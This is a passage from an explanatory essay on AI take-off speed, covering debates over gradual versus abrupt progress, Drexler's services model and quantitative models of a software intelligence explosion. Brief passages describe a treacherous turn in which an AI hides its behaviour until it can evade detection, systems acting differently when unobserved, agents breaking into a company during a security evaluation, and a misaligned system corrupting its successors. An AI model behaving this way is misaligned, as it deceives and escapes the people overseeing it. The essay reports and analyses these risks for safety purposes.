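A broader measure looks more favourable to Christiano. Epoch AI reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at about 15 points a year. In September 2026 it put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Progress therefore sped up once, around 2024, and has been steady since.

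Progress on single benchmarks has been far less steady. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's score used ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles, so it is the fairest one to compare with earlier scores. With a different harness, which used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working memory, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day.

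Both patterns can come from the same underlying progress. A benchmark score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and it moves fastest when a model's ability is close to the difficulty of the test. While models are too weak, they can improve a lot and still fail almost every puzzle. If each ARC-AGI-3 score is treated, as a simplification, as a model's chance of solving a puzzle, the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose about 86-fold from March to July but only about fourfold from July to September. Yet the score rose by about 30 points in the first period and 32 in the second. Three scores from two developers can't establish a trend, but they illustrate why a jump in score is a poor measure of the gain in ability.

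An index combines many such curves. As models finish one benchmark, they start improving on another, so the average rises smoothly. The average would also rise smoothly if one important skill jumped while the others stayed on trend. The index also leaves out any skill that its benchmarks don't measure.

The record therefore can't settle the dispute. Yudkowsky's threshold could still lie ahead, and his view allows for steady progress up to it. Christiano's view allows for sudden gains on a new benchmark that few people had worked on. He also defines slow take-off in terms of world output, which has not yet doubled in four years, let alone in one. A better test would be whether AI research speeds up gradually, since developers already spend heavily on it. It would support Christiano's view if AI doubled the overall pace of research and months passed before the next doubling, and Yudkowsky's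 if a modest speed-up turned into runaway improvement within days.

### Many services instead of one agent

If Christiano is right, many organisations will probably have powerful AI, but each could still own something like Bostrom's superintelligent agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questions whether anyone needs such an agent. He calls his alternative Comprehensive AI Services. People would have access to many AI systems that each perform a limited task at a superhuman level, such as translating a text or designing an engine. Some of these services would develop new ones, so together they could do anything a general agent could.

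His account of self-improvement follows from this. Advances in AI let people automate more and more tasks, including those that make up AI research. One system might search for better network designs while another tests the results. Progress could then become extremely fast without any system rewriting itself, because advances would feed back into the research process as a whole. People would still choose which applications to build and release, and they could check those applications without slowing the basic research.

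Translation is Drexler's main example of why this could be safe. A superhuman translation system might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its task ends when it has translated the text, so it has no reason to acquire resources or prevent people from switching it off. Drexler uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue against the fear of power-seeking machines, since the thesis also allows a very intelligent system to have a small, bounded goal.

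Competition is the obvious difficulty, because a company that relies on bounded services needs people to define the tasks and combine the results, while a rival could tell an agent to increase profits and leave it alone. Drexler replies that an agent adds no ability that the services lack, and that competitive pressure gives managers little reason to hand over strategic decisions they can make with AI advice. That is plausible for a large firm with plenty of managers, but less so for someone who wants an AI to earn money without supervision. Ngo, who discussed the model with Drexler several times, wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that its ideas were important but that he doubted many of its conclusions.

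Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler thought his abstract model fitted reality "quite well", although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He was right that companies would sell AI as services and use it to automate their own research. But one general model now often does the work of hundreds of specialised ones, and companies run the same model as a translator or as an agent that works for hours with access to tools. The difference between a service and an agent now depends partly on how somebody sets up the model, so it is easy to turn one into the other.

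Drexler acknowledged that services could help malicious people, be addictive, or make dangerous agents easier to build. He also thought researchers needed to study when a combination of services might start to behave like an agent.

### Whether early failures teach the right lessons

If weaker systems come first, weaker versions of later failures should come first too. For example, an AI that is bad at deceiving people should appear before one that is good at it, and developers could study the first to prepare for the second. Christiano expected a slow take-off to make the importance of AI obvious well before the greatest danger, which would give researchers time to try several approaches to safety and governments time to respond. Some people go further and want AI to arrive soon, as long as take-off is slow. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes that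 case and reports finding it stronger than expected.

Christiano was more cautious about how much the extra time would help. He wrote that the process might last only a few years and that people could easily fail to use that time. He also regards the basic problem of alignment as separate from the speed of take-off. Gradual progress gives developers more chances to solve it, but a system that improves gradually can still have the wrong aims.

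Yudkowsky doubts that the lessons would carry over to more capable systems, because a gradual take-off could still end in something like Bostrom's treacherous turn. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide everything, so a small, continuous improvement in ability could change its behaviour abruptly. Even earlier, a weak system might learn to avoid whatever its operators punish, and they could mistake this for good character.

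Early warnings can still be useful. Developers can test whether a system behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching, and a weak system may fail to hide the difference. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, a failure that people could observe and investigate. But a repair that stops one kind of break-in may work only on systems that can't recognise the test. To know whether it will work on a stronger system, developers need to understand why the agents broke in.

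If capability is spread across many systems, rivals could check a misaligned AI. But safe systems might have to compete with unsafe ones already in use, and any restriction that made them safer could also make them less competitive. People could also lose influence gradually, without any single system seizing power.

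## The software intelligence explosion model

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about take-off largely through analogies with evolution and earlier inventions. In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to put numbers on the question in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He measured progress by "effective compute", the processing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms. He guessed that an AI able to do all cognitive work would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20% of it. In his model, spending on chips and research would rise as the profits became obvious, and AI would do a growing share of the research. He expected AI to cross the gap in about three years, with roughly a 15% chance of less than one year, and to reach superintelligence within another year unless people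 chose to go slower.

Much of the growth in that model comes from more and better chips, and chip factories take years to build. Davidson and Daniel Eth later asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any new chips, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start from the point when AI can do every task in AI research, and they hold the stock of chips fixed. Only software improves, which they take to include algorithms, training data and the programs people build around a model. If progress still keeps accelerating, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

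### The research equation

The model comes from the economics of innovation. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research raises productivity, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply to software:

*(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)*

The left-hand side is the growth rate of *A*, the efficiency of the software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given chip. *I* is research effort and *θ* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The two exponents stand for two kinds of diminishing returns:

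- **Parallel work (λ).** If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. If λ is 0.5, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by only 41%.
- **Ideas running out (β).** People find the easy improvements first. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate that the same effort can produce by 29%.

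While people do the research, *I* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI can do all of it, *I* is proportional to *A × C*, where *C* is the number of chips available to run AI researchers and *A* is how efficiently the software uses them. Doubling *A* therefore doubles the research workforce, even with the same number of chips.

The AI workforce could be large from the start. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected many millions within a few years. But the first AI to match a human researcher might have to "think" for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts until better software reduced the thinking time needed.

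### Why the threshold is 1

Replacing *I* with *A × C* and holding *C* fixed gives:

*(1/A) × dA/dt = constant × A^(λ − β)*

Better software now enlarges the workforce, which raises software's growth rate by a power of λ, but it also uses up easy ideas, which lowers the growth rate by a power of β. The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to software research. Growth accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

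Researchers can estimate *r* before any AI does research. When research effort grows at a steady rate, the Jones equation implies that software efficiency eventually grows at *r* times that rate. So *r* is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, whether humans or AI supply that effort.

Eth and Davidson explain the threshold with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Suppose that two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them, and if the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce doubles each time. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in six weeks. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, but in the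 second the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The value of *r* is about 0.63 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

With no loss from parallel work (λ = 1), each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical first doubling of six months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
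|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | About 510 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 20 months |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings would take just under 21 months in total, but real limits would stop them well before then. The twentieth doubling would take about six hours, which is too short to train or test a large model. A fixed set of chips can also do only so much useful work, and *r* has to fall to zero as software approaches that maximum. Eth and Davidson see no reason for the maximum to be only slightly above human level, since humans are presumably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science rather than the cleverest possible.

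The pace also depends on λ, which reflects how well research can be done in parallel. In general, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. If *r* is still 2 but λ is 0.3, each doubling takes 90% as long as the last, and the total is about five years instead of 21 months. People who agree that *r* is well above 1 can therefore expect explosions of very different speeds if they disagree about λ.

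Progress can also be fast when *r* is below 1. In Eth and Davidson's example, *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months. They think this might be roughly as fast as the best AI systems improve today, including gains from chips and spending, but it would happen when AI could already do all AI research.

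### Estimates of the returns to research

Most of the evidence on *r* comes from Erdil and colleagues, who compared the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency in several fields. Computer vision and reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error) are the closest to modern AI. The others are chess programs and two older kinds of problem-solving software: satisfiability solvers, which search for a way to make a logical formula true, and linear programming solvers, which find the best allocation of something under constraints.

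| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.25 to 3.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but the whole interval is above 1 only for satisfiability solvers, which have little in common with language models. Eth and Davidson give the most weight to computer vision.

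The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because it is hard to know what to count as research effort. For chess, it could be the few people who work on the best programs or everyone who studies game-playing software, and in a young field the first group can grow much faster than the second. A count of chess programmers also leaves out outsiders whose ideas they use, such as the inventors of neural networks, which suddenly improved the chess program Stockfish when its developers added them in 2020. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of effort explains the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

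Efficiency is hard to measure as well. The vision estimate concerns the computing power needed to train a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing power needed to run one. The estimate also leaves out new abilities, which have contributed more to AI's usefulness than doing the same things with less computing power. Eth and Davidson adjust for new abilities and for improvements made after the main training run, and get a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power grew every year for researchers in all these fields but would not grow in this scenario.

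Evidence from 2026 has not settled which side of the threshold *r* is on. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits the returns into two parts and gets an explosion in 49% of simulations.

### How fast and how far

Whether *r* is above 1 does not determine how much would happen in a year. That depends on how fast progress is when the loop starts and how much room software has to improve. Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to estimate both in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start with an AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times as much labour. Their simulation has four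 main parameters:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Number of times the pace doubles when the number of parallel researchers doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is far smaller than 900 because researchers get in each other's way and have to share a fixed supply of chips for experiments. In a survey, five AI researchers expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of about 5. If software accounts for half of progress, that average implies a tenfold speed-up in software. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

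Their median for *r* shows how much judgement goes into the model. They start with 1.4, the estimate for computer vision, double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments is fixed, and to 1.7 because researchers lose the easy discoveries that come with moving to larger machines. Finally, they subtract 0.5 for the progress they expect before full automation, which leaves 1.2. Each adjustment has a reason, but several are nearly as large as the original estimate, and the last takes *r* most of the way from 1.7 to the threshold.

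Estimating the room for improvement takes even more guesswork. A human brain may use about 10^24 computing operations in a lifetime of learning, and Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore be a roughly 10,000-fold gain. They think software could go much further, because people learn from relatively little data, spend much of their time on irrelevant things and cannot copy knowledge directly between brains. Altogether they allow for efficiency gains of 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

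The simulation draws a value for each parameter at random, then calculates one doubling after another. After every doubling it lowers *r* a little, so that *r* reaches zero at the ceiling. With a starting value of 1.2, *r* falls below 1 about a sixth of the way there, and progress begins to slow. Over many runs, the results were:

| Amount of AI progress | Fits into one year | Fits into four months |
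|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the first column to 60% and 20%. A year's worth of progress here means the progress made in a recent year, when both chips and software improved. Since only software improves in the simulation, making three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as it did recently.

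The one-year results depend heavily on the initial speed-up. Under the model's distribution, this speed-up has about a 60% chance of being at least sixfold and about a 17% chance of being at least twentyfold, which is enough for ten years of progress in one. The one-year results would therefore look almost the same even if the pace never changed after the first day. To reject them, someone who doubts that *r* is above 1 would still have to explain why 900 times as much labour would not speed up research several times over. The feedback loop matters more over shorter periods. Fitting ten years of progress into four months requires software to advance 60 times as fast as it did recently, and no run starts above 32 times, so any run that does this must have accelerated.

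Davidson and Houlden call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. The model treats capability as a single quantity and extends recent trends smoothly, so it leaves out the possibility of a radically new method or a sudden end to progress with current ones. It also holds chips fixed, which probably makes the results too low, since developers would keep buying more. In a second version, AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changes, at 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, apparently because this version starts with a higher *r* and more room to improve.

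### Whether labour can replace experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a million extra researchers might achieve little if they all have to wait for the same chips. In economics, the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits what any number of researchers can achieve.

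Davidson considers this objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. He calculates that if σ is about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That would still mean a year of progress every 12 days, so the limit would offer little reassurance at first. But once extra labour stopped helping, progress would slow because ideas would keep getting harder to find.

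Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper over that period relative to researchers' wages. If firms respond to such a change by using far more computing per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. The result depended on how they defined the second input:

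| What researchers need besides labour | Estimate of σ | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of any kind | 2.58 | Labour can replace compute, so an explosion is possible if r is above 1 |
| Experiments nearly as large as the leading models | −0.10 | Labour cannot replace experiments, so an explosion is implausible |

The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean no substitution, and an explosion would then require ideas to become *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is unlikely, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

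Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on only 27 observations, one per firm per year, and the data on research computing are especially weak. A news report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing at a third of its spending on training, and Whitfill and Wu apply that ratio to every firm and year. This assumption makes the number of large experiments a firm can run constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also fragile. When they calculate the price of computing differently, σ drops from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, although they describe all their checks as giving similar results. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, asking managers how much they would gain from doubling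 each.

Eth and Davidson have several replies to the objection. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts, and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could also improve prompts and the software around a model, work that needs fewer chips. And developers can learn a lot about large models from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

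The first reply works only if useful experiments can stay the same size. If they have to be nearly as large as the leading model, better algorithms make both the experiments and the leading model more powerful, but Whitfill and Wu point out that the chips can still run only the same number of near-frontier experiments. Testing ideas at a thousandth of full size allows a thousand times as many experiments, but that is a one-off gain. To sustain an explosion, AI researchers would have to learn to draw conclusions from smaller and smaller experiments.

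Some evidence counts against the simplest version of the objection. The ratio of labour to computing power in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. When a reader pointed this out, Davidson agreed that it counted against the formula he had used, but thought it counted less against the version based on near-frontier experiments. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether ideas that work in small models also work in large ones. Chan and colleagues regard the evidence as mixed, and outside researchers can't easily collect more, because testing an idea at full size takes the computing power of a leading developer.

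### The time it takes to retrain

Even if chips are plentiful, new models take time to train. The longest training runs now last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If each generation of AI had to finish training before it could help design the next, the loop could repeat only about four times a year.

Eth and Davidson reply that developers can choose how long to train. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for building a better model. Developers have little reason to give up capability for speed today, but they would have more reason if a model was likely to be out of date by the time it was ready. They could also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch.

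Davidson and Houlden tested this by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. They roughly estimate that, in an explosion, software has to double about five times before the pace doubles. Under the new rule, it has to double a sixth time to make up for the shorter training run. The results hardly changed, with a 57% chance of three years of progress in one year and a 19% chance of ten years of progress in one year. But this shows only that better software could make up for shorter runs. The calculation does not apply if training a much better model takes some minimum amount of time.

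A fixed training time would not necessarily make the transition safer either. Three years of progress is about a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute. If that increase were spread over four training runs in a year, each run would bring a five- to sixfold jump, the kind of large step between releases that Ord worries about.

### How long people could keep checking

The key quantity for safety is the time between the automation of AI research and the first systems whose work people can no longer check. Nobody knows how capable those systems would have to be, so any estimate of that time depends on an assumption. Suppose that checking fails once AI has made three years' worth of progress beyond the level of top human researchers, which is about the gap between GPT-2, which could barely hold a conversation, and the first ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden's figures would then imply about a 40%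 chance that this progress takes four months or less, and about a 60% chance that it takes a year or less.

These figures assume that nobody stops to understand what the AI systems have done or to make sure it is safe. Developers could lengthen the period by pausing, but they would have to decide to pause while their AI was producing improvements faster than ever.

Checking could also fail much earlier because there is too much work to check. If AI does 900 times as much research as the people it replaced, and checking a piece of work takes 1% as long as doing it, each of those people would have nine days of checking to do every day. They would have to check only a sample or let other AI systems do the checking. Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem, and add that people who no longer do the research may lose the expertise to notice when something is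 wrong. They might then miss a misaligned system corrupting its successors, as Ord fears one could, and be unable to tell whether safety research done by AI was sound.

Testing would be under similar pressure. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so their median initial speed-up would cut the doubling time to about 11 days, roughly as long as METR needs to evaluate one model. Rules based on computing power would also work badly, because the chips would stay the same while the AI running on them improved.

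Eth and Davidson therefore want developers to measure software progress and disclose it to trusted outsiders before anything unusual happens. They also suggest that companies promise not to exceed some pace, perhaps five times the recent one, unless they have strong security, monitoring for misaligned AI and outside approval of major decisions. But with a median initial speed-up of eight, a developer would pass that limit as soon as it fully automated its research, so the precautions would have to be ready before then. The model does not cover how hard they are to develop or how likely they are to work.

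The model also leaves out rival developers. Even if they agreed to slow down, they might find it hard to check on each other, since better algorithms are much easier to hide than new data centres.

The model also does not predict when AI will be able to do all AI research, but it suggests that acceleration is more likely if this happens earlier. People would have found fewer improvements by then, so *r* would be more likely to still be above 1. They would also have had less time to prepare.

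## Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

The software model starts from the day AI can do every task in AI research. AI can't do that yet, but it already does a growing share of the work, which raises the question of how strong the loop is now. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that it is too weak to keep accelerating by itself. In October, Tadepalli found that, on recent trends, it is almost exactly at the threshold for doing so. Both papers draw on the growth equation from the last section. In August, Ord had argued that such equations make infinite growth look much easier to reach than it is.

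### Why the usual equations reach infinity

When AI does all the research, most models of the loop reduce to a power law:

*dA/dt = k × A^p*

Here *A* is capability or efficiency. Growth is exponential if *p* is 1 and faster than exponential if *p* is above 1. With AI labour alone, *p* is 1 + λ − β, while *r*, the returns to software research, is λ/β. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, but their values can be far apart. For example, if λ is 0.3 and β is 0.15, *r* is 2 and *p* is 1.15.

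Under a power law, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. If *p* is 1.5, that ratio is 0.71, and if *p* is 1.01, it is 0.993. With any fixed ratio below 1, the doubling times add up to a finite total, so the curve has a vertical asymptote, a date at which the formula gives infinite capability. A power law therefore can't describe growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote.

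Ord shows that some equations produce growth that speeds up for ever without becoming infinite in a finite time. Suppose the doublings take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on, with the *n*th taking 12/*n* months. The doubling time falls towards zero, but the total time has no limit. Ten doublings take just under three years and a thousand take about seven and a half. Growth follows roughly this pattern if *dA/dt* is proportional to *A* × log *A*. That could happen if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the others produce more results to build on. Ord admits that few continuous equations behave this way, and that diminishing returns could easily keep growth from following this pattern.

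### Improvement in cycles

A larger problem is that the power law treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain in capability immediately sped up research. In practice, a company has to finish training a model before the model can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one pass around the loop the *generation time*.

Suppose each cycle takes three months and increases capability by the square of its current level. Starting from 1, capability reaches 2 after three months, 6 after six months, 42 after nine and 1,806 after a year. If the same rule applies continuously, capability becomes infinite after three months. With separate cycles, it stays finite, because only a finite number of cycles fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

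An asymptote is therefore possible only if the cycles get shorter. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if the cycle lengths sum to a finite total and the gains sum to infinity. As the table shows, even enormous gains can't make up for cycles that shrink too slowly.

| Length of successive cycles, in months | Gain from each cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6, … | The square of current capability | Enormous growth, no asymptote |
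| 6, 3, 2, 1.5, … | The square of current capability | Even faster growth, no asymptote |
| 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75, … | The same fixed amount | Infinite capability within a year |
| 6, 3, 1.5, 1, 1, 1, … | A doubling | Eventually 4,096-fold growth a year, no asymptote |

If each cycle takes half as long as the last, even a small fixed gain per cycle produces a vertical asymptote. But the tenth cycle would take less than nine hours and the twentieth about 30 seconds. It is hard to believe that any process could produce a better AI researcher that quickly.

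Ord thinks generation times are particularly likely to have a minimum. An AI can rewrite the program around it in seconds, but that program is a small part of what makes a model good at research, so the gains would soon run out. Finding a better way to train a model from scratch takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades.

A floor on cycle length rules out the asymptote but still allows very fast growth. In the last row of the table, capability doubles twelve times a year. If capability means effective compute, which has recently grown about tenfold a year, that is more than three and a half years of progress at the recent rate every year. In Ord's sketch of the transition, growth starts out exponential at the pace of human research and accelerates as automation shortens the cycles. Once the cycles reach the floor, growth settles into a much steeper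 exponential, until it approaches some limit and levels off.

Davidson and Houlden's simulation allowed developers to shorten training runs as far as necessary. If real developers can't, the acceleration ends earlier than it does in the simulation. Ord proposes that governments require leading developers to report their generation times, which would at least show how close they are to a floor.

The theorem gives little reason to feel safer, since hardly anyone expected progress to become literally infinite. Ord points out that if automation simply made everything ten times as fast, a year would bring a decade of progress with no change in the shape of the curve. The theorem is more useful as a warning that measurements over a limited period can neither prove nor exclude an asymptote, because an asymptote depends on the whole future course of the curve. Such measurements can still help show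 whether the loop is currently strong enough to speed up progress.

### How much a better model adds to research

Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into links and measure each by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The strength of the whole loop is the product of three of these numbers:

- **Return to research:** how much more efficient software becomes, in the long run, when research effort rises. This is close to *r*.
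- **Capability response:** how much more capable AI becomes when software is more efficient.
- **Research response:** how much research effort rises when AI is more capable.

If the product is 0.6, a 1% improvement in software leads, through better AI and more research, to a further 0.6% improvement, then 0.36%, and so on until the effect fades. If the product is above 1, each improvement is larger than the last, and progress keeps speeding up without more people or chips.

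Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year in their data. They define capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index and get a capability response of about 6.5, which means that tripling software efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. To sustain acceleration, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, so each point would have to raise research productivity by roughly 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 are one point apart.

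No study has measured the research response directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a 2026 Anthropic survey, engineers estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

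The result is fragile, because plausible changes to the inputs move it a long way in both directions:

| Change to the calculation | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| Productivity doubled instead of quadrupling | 0.3 |
| None | 0.6 |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.1 |
| Software efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.2 |

All of these changes are plausible. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. One estimate they cite, however, puts software efficiency growth at tenfold a year. They also assume companies spent little on running AI researchers, but in July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If that spending is now large, research effort has grown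 faster than they assume, which would lower the return to research unless software progress has sped up too.

An average over 16 points also hides any trend, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the loop is getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic says its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, but the comparison of decisions is more interesting because many people expect judgement to be the last thing AI learns.

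The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment at METR with NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. METR estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in training speed. AI agents found their first improvements more cheaply than that, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general. Still, it suggests that running more agents can quickly stop helping, even when each one is a good programmer.

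Cunningham and colleagues also consider economic feedback loops, in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips and data. The strengths of these loops add to the strength of the software loop, so if the software loop has a strength of 0.6, the economic loops need to contribute only 0.4 for the combined feedback to sustain itself. The economic loops are slower, and nobody has good estimates of their strength.

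### Faster progress in some skills only

The feedback loop needs only the skills that improve AI, but an index combines all capabilities into one number. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which determine how useful AI is in the wider economy. If better algorithms strengthen narrow capabilities much more than broad ones, AI research could accelerate for some time while most other work changes slowly. They think this is more likely in the near term than acceleration in all kinds of work, because AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics.

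Even within AI research, some parts may improve much faster than others. Suppose half the computation in training goes to a process that AI can optimise and half to one that it can't. Eliminating the first half entirely would only double overall efficiency. Other improvements soon reach a limit. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches 50% of the chip's maximum speed, no programmer can make it more than twice as fast. A feedback loop that relied on such gains would produce rapid growth and then slow down, unless AI also learned to improve the parts holding it back.

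A spurt could still do lasting damage. Alignment research is probably on the slow side of this divide, since nobody has an automatic test of whether a model has good aims. Developers might then have AI that is much better at programming, and possibly at breaking into computers, without a comparable improvement in their ability to control it. The slow side might also catch up suddenly. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a narrow system trying to raise a benchmark score might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples.

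### Better researchers and more of them

Tadepalli objects to a different simplification. In the standard research equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so some number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model separates two kinds of progress:

- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
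- **Efficiency** is how much work AI gets out of each chip on those tasks. Doing the same task better also counts as efficiency.

Making AI more efficient can't speed up research without limit while some tasks still need people. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and is in unlimited supply. People can then concentrate on the other 10%, but if every task is essential, research can go at most ten times as fast. Tadepalli's central assumption is less strict, because it lets plentiful work on some tasks partly make up for scarce work on others. The limit is then about 370 times, but further efficiency still can't raise it.

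If AI learns to do nearly every task but never becomes more efficient, a fixed number of chips provides a fixed amount of AI labour, which developers have to spread over more tasks. Progress then slows, because ideas keep getting harder to find and the workforce doesn't grow. In the long run, the rate of progress depends on whichever improves more slowly, the range of tasks AI can do or its efficiency.

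Tadepalli calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability return is the number of times the limit imposed by the remaining human tasks doubles for the same increase in effort. An explosion requires both returns to be above 1. He estimates them from recent trends, then runs 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain input from a range of published or plausible values.

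| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
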